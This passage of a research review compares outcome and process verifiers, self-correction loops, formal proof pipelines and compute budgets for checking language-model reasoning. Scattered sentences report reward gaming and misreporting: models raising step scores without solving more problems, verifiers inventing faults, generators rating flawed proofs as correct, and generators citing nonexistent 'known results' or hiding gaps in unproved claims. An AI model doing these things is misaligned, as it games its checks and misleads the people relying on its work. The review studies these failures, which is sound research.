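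The two studies mostly differ in scale. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and they started their process verifier from the trained outcome verifier, which would have made the two verifiers more alike. Lightman and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount of step data does about as well as a large amount of outcome data, which fits the earlier finding. Difficulty also matters, because most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more is wrong adds little. If the first mistake in a ten-step solution is equally likely to be at any step, a label that locates it adds another 3.3 bits of information.

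### Can final answers teach a verifier about steps?

Verifiers trained only on final answers can learn to check individual steps to some extent. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the predictions of such a verifier matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the verifier than working out the answer, and warn that this may be particular to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to verifiers that write out their reasoning. It rewards them only for a correct verdict on the final answer, and reports that they also get better at checking individual steps.

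*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies the question mathematically. It assumes that a solution's total reward is the sum of its steps' rewards and that the learner sees only the totals. If steps recur in different combinations, the learner can work out from the totals what each step contributes. Suppose step X followed by step Y earns 1.0, X followed by Z earns 0.6, and W followed by Y earns 0.7. Replacing Y with Z lowers the total by 0.4, and replacing X with W lowers it by 0.3, so W followed by Z should earn 0.3, even if nobody has tried that combination.

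For solutions of H steps and N recorded totals, they prove that the error in predicting a new policy's average reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/N)

apart from logarithmic factors. C measures how much more often the new policy takes any particular step in a particular situation than the policy that produced the data. To keep this bound fixed, a solution twice as long needs eight times as many examples. That is a real cost, but a far smaller one than exponential growth.

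If a language model's "situation" includes everything written so far, the situation at the last step is practically the whole solution, and C becomes as large as the exponential quantity the theorem was meant to avoid. The result is useful only where many different partial solutions count as the same situation. Still, it shows that totals are not inherently too coarse to learn from.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the expected result, not for the expected result after it. A step that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80% does harm even though the solution remains promising, while a step that raises it from 10% to 40% helps. The two measures rank candidates for the same next step identically, but they can differ when a search compares steps from different partial solutions.

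### Longer reasoning and other subjects

Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond maths. They trained outcome and process verifiers under the same conditions, each with and without written reasoning. In maths, with human step labels, the process verifier that gave scores directly beat the equivalent outcome verifier, as in 2023. These two direct-scoring verifiers were about equal on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects including law and medicine. The process verifier that wrote out its reasoning did poorly on MMLU-Pro, while the outcome verifier that wrote out its reasoning improved results in every subject.

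One cause is that newer models often try an approach, notice a mistake and recover. A process verifier that stops at the first mistake rejects the whole solution, but an outcome verifier can give credit for the recovery. The step labels for MMLU-Pro also came from a language model and contained errors. In a separate test on maths, adding errors to the labels hurt the direct-scoring process verifier badly but hardly affected the outcome verifier that wrote out its reasoning. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against step checking with model-generated labels than against step checking in general.

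Better automatic labels are possible, even without an answer key. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each step of a solution 16 times and used the majority vote as the label. They trained process verifiers on these labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. The scores below combine accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions.

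| Source of the step labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| One check per step | 63.9 |
| One check per step, with the answer key | 66.4 |
| Vote over 16 checks, no answer key | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the small lead over the answer key to the key's influence on the checking model, which tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. When they marked 788 steps themselves, the vote across repeated checks agreed with them on 89%, compared with 76% for a single check. However, voting cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

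### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer cannot catch flawed derivations that end in the right answer, and these are common on difficult problems. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected several models' responses to 2,500 science, maths and engineering problems. Human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

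The resulting benchmark has 2,530 responses that are hard to judge. A verifier gets the answer key and has to decide whether the final answer is right and whether the derivation supports it. GPT-5 with extended reasoning judged the final answer correctly 90% of the time and the whole solution correctly 88% of the time. The same two figures were 90% and 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, and 89% and 73% for CompassVerifier, a 32-billion-parameter model built to compare answers with a key. Since the benchmark leaves out the easy cases, these figures understate how well verifiers do on ordinary solutions.

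Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, but it does matter to a student who wants an explanation. It can also matter in training, because rewarding a lucky answer reinforces the reasoning behind it. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that required both a right answer and a sound derivation. It scored 7 to 9 points higher on three sets of competition problems than the same model rewarded for final answers alone.

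### Step scores as a training reward

That result favours checking the reasoning, but not necessarily scoring each step, because the verifier gave a single judgement of the whole derivation. Rahman and colleagues' best training result also came from a single judgement. Their verifier wrote out a check of every step, but the reward was its final verdict. Training this way gave an average of 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training with the answer key. A version that judged the steps without explaining its judgements was better at locating mistakes on ProcessBench, but this did not make it more useful for training, where it reached only 44.1% as a reward.

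Step scores used directly as rewards have a weaker record. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier work that process verifiers had not done substantially better than outcome verifiers in reinforcement learning, and were less stable and took more resources. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can encourage needlessly long reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a bonus for good-looking steps in a wrong solution can teach a model to write fluent wrong solutions. Its method uses step scores only to rank wrong solutions against each other, so a right answer remains the main goal.

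*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the use of step scores further. Its training method compares several solutions to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from the final-answer check when all of them fail. That happened on 42% of MATH training problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. VeriGate uses step scores only on those problems, and uses the final-answer check when some solutions pass and others fail. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 12%. When step scores replaced the final-answer check entirely, the model learned to earn higher step scores without getting more answers right.

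## What changes when the verifier's criticism goes back to the generator?

A verifier that only selects can't improve the candidates it receives. The earlier program that returns the middle element of a sorted list gives the wrong median for lists of even length. If all ten candidates share that fault, coverage is zero and even a perfect verifier has no correct program to select. But a verifier could also report that the program returned 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the median is 2.5. With that report in its prompt, the generator may well write a correct program on its next attempt, even though ten independent attempts failed.

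When the generator revises its work using the verifier's criticism, the system can reach a right answer even if none of the first attempts was right. Written criticism can also carry far more information than a choice among n candidates, which conveys at most log2 n bits. The risk is that revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a selection rule can overlook a right answer but not alter it.

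### Repairs minus spoiled answers

In one cycle, the generator answers a question, the verifier writes a criticism, and the generator reads both and answers again. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·r − p·b

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, counted both kinds of change for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that criticised and revised its own answers. The questions were Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Of 100 first answers, 59 were right. One revision repaired 27 of the 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones, so accuracy rose by 27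 − 12 = 15 points, to 74%. (With only 100 answers, the margin of error is about 12 points.)

Here r is 66% and b is 20%. At those rates, revision helps only when p is below r/(r + b), or 76%. A generator that was right 90% of the time would lose 12 points of accuracy. If the rates stayed the same, a second revision would raise accuracy from 74% to 76%, and further revisions would leave it there. To improve beyond that, the system has to break fewer right answers or repair more of the wrong ones.

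### The negative result of 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fix their own reasoning without outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In another version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, which makes b zero.

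| Model and benchmark | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Loop stopped by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CSQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CSQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K could rise by at most 4.5 points but could fall much further. GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on the common-sense questions in CSQA, probably because the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to review the answer nudged the model towards another option. Different wordings of the request changed the size of the loss, but none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

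The gains with the answer key are also weak evidence that criticism helps. CSQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would have risen from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, close to the measured 89.7%.

Some earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked. Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed part of that success to the use of answer keys and part to poor first prompts. On one constrained writing task, the request for feedback contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When the researchers moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate by criticising each other's answers. The debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote of nine.

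### What later models gain from their own criticism

The Gemma 3 4B count shows that a newer model can gain from criticising itself, at least on one kind of puzzle. The 1-billion-parameter version repaired about as many answers as it spoiled. It could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, accepting 32% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The 4B model accepted 52% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones.

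These rates allow a rough test of whether the content of the criticism matters. If the generator ignored the criticism and wrote a fresh answer whenever the verifier rejected the first, accuracy on a problem would change by p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR), which is about 2 points for the 4B model at p = 0.59. The measured gain was 15 points, so the model probably benefited from the criticism or from seeing its earlier attempt. However, the puzzles had only two or three people, and so only four or eight possible answers, which makes it fairly easy to fix a wrong one by elimination.

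Qi and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the revised answer whenever the verifier had rejected the original and accepted the revision. The table compares this method with training on the model's own verdicts alone (at the best acceptance threshold they tried) and with training on true labels. Every figure is the accuracy of a single, unrevised answer on puzzles with two to eight people.

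| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own revisions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The 12B model came within a point of the result with true labels, which Qi and colleagues attribute to its being better at writing criticism and acting on it. The comparison slightly favors self-criticism, because the models in the last column had only one round of training. A second round with true labels, on harder puzzles, raised the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%. The Qwen model stayed far below its result with true labels, so other model families may not come as close as the 12B model did.

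### Loops for olympiad proofs

A request to "review your answer" is a crude form of criticism. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave the verifier a much more specific job. One model plays every role, under different prompts:

1. The generator writes a proof, then gets a second reasoning budget to improve it.
2. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, checks each step, and writes a bug report. It has instructions not to fix anything. It sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in justification.
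3. An optional review deletes false complaints from the report.
4. The generator revises the proof. If it disagrees with a complaint, it can rewrite the passage to be clearer instead of changing the argument.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the proof either passes the verifier five times in a row or keeps showing serious faults. Unlike the 2023 loops, steps 3 and 4 protect correct answers.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 filled all the roles. In a separate evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked the one it judged best. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The same evaluators later ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

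It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from criticism. The pipeline also used prompts that stressed rigour and ran the procedure several times. Gemini nearly always used up its reasoning budget on the first draft, and Huang and Yang saw the proofs improve noticeably in the second half of step 1, before the verifier had read anything. They didn't give the pipeline and best-of-32 equal compute or measure the verifier's error rates, though they report that it seldom missed a critical error.

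Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained the verifier instead of relying on a prompt. It reads a problem, a proof and a marking guide, but no reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the training reward depended only on how close this mark was to an expert's, so a verifier could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right low mark even if it invented the faults. Invented faults would do no harm in a system that only uses the marks to choose between proofs, but when the criticism goes back to the generator, they can lead it to rewrite a sound step.

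The researchers closed the loophole with a second verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the mark. Adding its score to the first verifier's reward raised the average quality of the fault lists from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the marks less accurate. This is the clearest ablation in the paper, but the second verifier was also used to measure that quality, so some of the rise may come from the first verifier learning to score well with the second without writing better fault lists.

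They also found that a generator tended to call its own proof correct even when the trained verifier easily found flaws. So they trained the generator to write a proof followed by an honest assessment of it:

reward = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the assessment)

The generator earns 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof that it rates as worthless and correctly explains why, and 1 for a perfect proof that it rates as perfect.

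In the simpler of two loops, the generator rereads its proof and its own assessment of it, then tries again until it gives itself full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, average proof quality rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. However, the trained verifier graded the proofs, and the extra attempts used more compute, so the result doesn't show that revising a proof works better than starting afresh.

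The larger loop combines criticism with selection. It starts with 64 proofs, and the verifier writes 64 assessments of each. In every round, the 64 highest-scoring proofs are each paired with eight assessments, mostly critical ones, and the generator writes a new proof from each proof-assessment pair. The loop stops when a proof passes all 64 assessments, or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90.

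Passing 64 checks is a far stricter test than passing five. If each check has a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw, the flaw survives five checks 77% of the time and 64 checks 4% of the time. But if each check also has a 1% chance of raising a false objection to a sound proof, that proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. More checks don't help with flaws that the verifier never spots. A loop may even drift towards such flaws, because it keeps rewriting the proof until the verifier raises no more objections.

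### Unsolved problems, checked in plain language

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same kind of loop to research mathematics (Google DeepMind, 2026). The verifier sends correct candidates to the final output, those needing minor fixes to a reviser, and the rest back to the generator for a new attempt. The system can also report that it has failed, which saved the researchers time. It has web search to help it avoid inventing references.

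In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four autonomously. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose human solutions were not yet public. These results are for the whole system, so they don't separate the verifier's contribution from the generator's.

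The rate of wrong answers is better evidence about the checking. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions from the Erdős search meaningfully correct. A low figure is to be expected, because when correct proofs are this rare, even a small false-positive rate can let through more wrong proofs than right ones. Some errors are also very hard to spot. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an Aletheia proof for FirstProof with a fatal mistake that a checker built on GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting precisely.

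*QED* (2026) has a better record on a smaller sample. It keeps its generator and verifier in separate conversations so that the verifier doesn't inherit the generator's reasoning. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs of research problems, and experts confirmed all 17. With so few acceptances, its true precision could still be as low as about 84%.

### Error messages from Lean

When Lean accepts a proof, there is little doubt that the proof is correct. Lean keeps a list of what remains to be shown and accepts the proof only when the list is empty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) also requires that the proof not rely on forbidden axioms and that Lean's own core be sound. Users have discussed one exploit, which developers have since fixed. Lean can still fail to accept a good proof, for instance by running out of time.

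When Lean rejects a proof, its error message shows where the proof failed and often what is still missing. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which is built around these messages. In its basic form, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, Lean checks it, and any error message goes into the prompt for the next edit. If an episode ends without a proof, the model adds notes on what it learned, and the next episode starts from there. A fuller version can also call AlphaProof, an older prover built for olympiad problems, and keeps a shared pool of partial proofs. Lean can't measure how promising an unfinished proof is, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks the partial proofs to decide which to develop.

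The fuller version solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The paper includes a condensed record of that version's work on problem 125, which had been open since 1996. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the equivalent set in base 4. The problem is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

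The generator guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline that rested on four unproved claims. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the fourth, which contained almost all the difficulty, so the generator split that claim into smaller ones. The new plan was to find powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, then show that the sums leave large gaps at those sizes. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the remaining pieces, and the complete proof passed Lean. A bare rejection of the first outline would not have shown which claim needed more work.

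Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions on the nine solved problems. The basic loop of Gemini and Lean also solved all nine. The fuller version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, including problem 125, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others they compared. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the basic loop with smaller Gemini models, so even a nearly perfect verifier with detailed error messages can't make up for a weak generator. (The test favours the fuller version, because the researchers chose the problems it had already solved.)

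None of those comparisons removed the error messages. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) comes closer, with one problem from the 2025 Putnam on which ten rounds of independent attempts failed but revision with feedback succeeded in five rounds. This is thin evidence, because a generator that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for proofs about cryptography, tested giving the generator more detail about the state of the proof. With the extra detail, the generator made about as many mistakes but spent much less of its budget recovering from them. Without it, the generator was more likely to choose a weak intermediate claim that passed immediately but made the rest of the proof harder.

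Formal checking can also repair a proof without anyone noticing. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the researchers gave a proof drafted by ChatGPT to Aristotle, a formal prover, which produced a complete Lean version. They found only later that one construction in the draft was wrong. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they saw that Aristotle had replaced it with one that worked.

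Lean is particularly useful for catching gaps that a generator glosses over. In a sample of AlphaProof Nexus's failures, the generator often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that slightly reworded the problem, even when prompted not to. In other cases it left a claim unproved and called it a known result, when no such result existed. A verifier that reads plain language might accept either kind of proof, but Lean treats both as unfinished.

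### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. AlphaProof Nexus marks which parts of a file the generator may edit, and a separate check confirms that the generator hasn't changed the statement. Neither safeguard detects a statement that was already wrong when the generator received it.

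That happened with problem 125. The original question asked about "density", and the first formal version used natural density, the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows. Some sets have no such limit, because the share keeps rising and falling. After the system proved that version, experts changed the statement to lower density, which always exists, and the system solved the problem again. Problem 741 needed a similar correction. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes another case, where the first Lean proof settled one reading of a vague question. After people agreed on the intended reading, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument and Aristotle proved that version too.

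A clear statement can still differ from the problem that was intended. AlphaProof Nexus proved a version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green that concerned real-valued functions. Green then explained that the problem was about complex-valued functions. The system could not solve that version unaided, but it did verify a counterexample that the researchers had found by numerical search.

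Language models can also write the formal statements, which makes such mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 open questions about number sequences into Lean. Before attempting each one, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. A definition can match those terms but be wrong for later ones, or the conjecture itself can be mistranslated, so people also reviewed the statements by hand. They confirmed that 44 of the proofs were correctly stated and new.

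## How should a fixed budget be divided between candidates and checks?

Computation spent on checking could have paid for more candidates instead. If a candidate costs c_g to write, one check costs c_v, and the verifier checks every candidate k times, then a budget of B buys

n = B / (c_g + k·c_v)

candidates, rounded down. A higher k can make the verdict on each candidate more reliable, but it leaves fewer candidates to choose from.

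Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and one check accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose also that a check takes as much compute as generating a candidate, which is roughly true when the verifier reasons in writing. The system takes the majority verdict of k checks on each candidate and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. The success formula for accept-or-reject verifiers gives these results.

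| Checks per candidate | Candidates, B = 32 | Success, independent errors | Success, same verdict every time | Candidates, B = 8 | Success, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40% | 40% | 4 | 35% |
| 3 | 8 | 49% | 39% | 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 37% | 1 | 19% |
| 7 | 4 | 49% | 35% | 1 | 19% |

With a budget of 32, extra checks improve results if the verifier's errors are independent. Sixteen candidates almost always include one the verifier accepts, so only a higher precision ceiling can help, and checking each candidate three times raises that ceiling from 40% to 51%. With a budget of 8, three checks per candidate make results worse because they leave only two candidates, and the verifier rejects both 42% of the time. Even with a budget of 32, extra checks are wasted if the verifier always repeats its first verdict.

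How much of the budget a check uses matters as much as its accuracy. If a check used a fiftieth as much as a candidate, a budget large enough for 32 unchecked candidates would cover 29 candidates with five independent checks each, and the success rate would reach 59%.

### Written checks against a plain vote

Majority vote spends the whole budget on candidates. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared it with best-of-n using a verifier that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The same model generated and checked the candidates, in some cases after extra training for checking.

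When Singhi and colleagues counted all the computation Llama-3.1-8B used on MATH, the verifier needed 8 times as much as majority vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. With 32 checks per candidate, the verifier matched majority vote with a quarter of the candidates. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so a candidate with its checks could take 65 times as much computation as the candidate alone. The pattern was the same for other models and benchmarks.

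| Model and benchmark | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the largest reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly doubled |

On MATH, the vote stopped improving at around 128 candidates, and the verifier overtook it only at budgets beyond that point. The verifier's advantage was largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A verifier trained for checking needed up to 16 times less compute than one that was only prompted. Most of the final gains are small and rest on few questions. For example, a 2.5% gain on the 64 GPQA questions is a difference of one or two questions.

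Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best split at each compute budget C with a written verifier. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of candidates grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per candidate as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many checks of each. The comparison with majority vote applies only where a system can count matching answers.

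### Adding a cheap score to the vote

Singhi and colleagues picked the candidate with the highest average verifier score, regardless of how many other candidates reached the same answer. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used both the score and the level of agreement, and their check took far less compute. Their verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and scores a solution in a single pass, without generating any text.

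In a weighted vote, each candidate adds its score to the total for its answer. Suppose five candidates answer 12 and score 0.3 each, three answer 15 and score 0.7 each, and one answers 20 and scores 0.95. Majority vote picks 12, best-of-n picks 20, and the weighted vote picks 15, which has the highest total, 2.1. A second method averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers that few candidates gave. The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

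| Selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The small verifier did worse than majority vote on both AIME sets when it chose the answer alone, probably because a few wrong answers got very high scores. Combining its scores with the vote mostly fixed this.

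Scoring 32 solutions took 2% as much computation as writing them. On a single graphics processor, writing them took 24 minutes and scoring them took under two seconds. Heimdall, a verifier with 32 billion parameters that reasons in writing, took 57 minutes to check all 32 solutions twice. With two checks per solution, Heimdall gave better results than scoring only at budgets above 2.2 × 10^16 operations, about enough to write 35 solutions.

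The leads over majority vote are less certain than they look when reported to a decimal place. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a 2.5-point lead is less than one problem, and the published error margins cover only the random choice of candidates. But a check that uses very little compute is worth adding even if the gain is small.

### When asking more judges hurts

Asking several judges and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes, but it also strengthens any mistake that most of them share. Iyengar proves exactly when this lowers the precision ceiling. Write TPR_k and FPR_k for the true-positive and false-positive rates of a majority of k calls. Going from one call to k calls lowers the ceiling if and only if

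FPR_k / FPR_1 > TPR_k / TPR_1

Extra judge calls hurt when they raise the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate. For example, suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and every call accepts the same 90% of its correct answers. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass any one call 75% of the time, while the others pass 5% of the time. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all the convincing ones, or 60%, so the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, falls from 56% to 50%.

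A higher false-positive rate does not do harm by itself. If every correct answer instead passed a single call 60% of the time, a large panel would accept all of them. The ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers would pass.

Iyengar tested the condition on real verdicts from the eight judges in Weaver's pool, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. The table compares the majority verdict of nine calls with the verdict of a single call.

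| | 500-problem MATH subset | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 1.05 times as many | 0.75 times as many |
| Correct answers accepted | 1.03 times as many | 1.07 times as many |
| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 72% | 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On the MATH subset, the extra calls did not help because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the extra calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions.

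The GPQA gains are for a fixed number of candidates, so they don't account for the compute used by judge calls. If a judge call takes as much compute as generating a candidate, then generating a candidate and checking it with nine calls takes five times as much compute as doing so with one. When Iyengar held the budget fixed, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best split on GPQA, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it.

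A simple formula shows how quickly extra judges lose their value. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ρ was 0.39, which gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the panel past 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

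Asking the same model again usually adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of a single Qwen3 model, so nine votes are worth barely more than one. Panels of a MiniMax model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so nine votes are worth about 1.4.

### More information from each check

When a language model rates an answer from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each score but normally reports only the most likely one, which discards the information in the other probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 give 4.6, while 90% and 10% give 4.9. Reporting only the most likely score would give 5 in both cases.

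Their tests used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks for agents. In one case, an agent had made two attempts to speed up a database query, and only one was correct. An ordinary judge compared the two attempts 100 times. It picked the correct one 12 times and declared a tie the other 88, so breaking ties by coin flip would have given the correct answer about 56 times. Averaging over the probabilities raised this to 69, and a 20-point scale raised it to 77.

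Across many pairs of attempts, a single fine-grained score was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones. Repeating the fine-grained check 16 times raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first few repeats. Kwok and colleagues attribute the smaller gains from later repeats to biases that recur on harder examples. They also split the judgement into three narrower questions, which asked whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs contained errors. Each question alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and the three together were 78.3% accurate.

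Using the verifier to choose among five attempts per task raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller. Choosing among three attempts, each from a different model, solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone. The verifier scored each pair of attempts 24 times, using three questions repeated eight times each, so these results show what thorough checking can do rather than the most efficient way to use a budget.

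Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first place the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbors, then compare all of them with a few leaders. For 20 candidates and two leaders, this takes 57 comparisons. With only five candidates, the method saves almost no comparisons.

### Matching the budget to the question

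Giving every question the same number of candidates is wasteful, because an easy question may need one and a hard one hundreds. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to adapt the strategy to a question's difficulty. It sorted the 500-problem MATH subset into five levels by how often a PaLM 2 model solved each problem, then found the best strategy for each level.

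On easier problems, where the first attempt is often nearly right, revising one answer repeatedly could work better. Harder problems tended to need independent attempts or a step-by-step search, which try different approaches. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute. On the hardest problems, no strategy helped much, and Snell and colleagues concluded that training a better model would be a better use of compute.

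The saving doesn't count the large amount of compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues based this estimate on the success rate over 2,048 samples, so a system limited to 64 candidates could not use their method to choose a strategy. For problems without an answer key, they replaced the success rate with the verifier's average score, but they still needed 2,048 samples.

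*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best strategy depends on the generator and the process verifier as well as on difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was best in every case.

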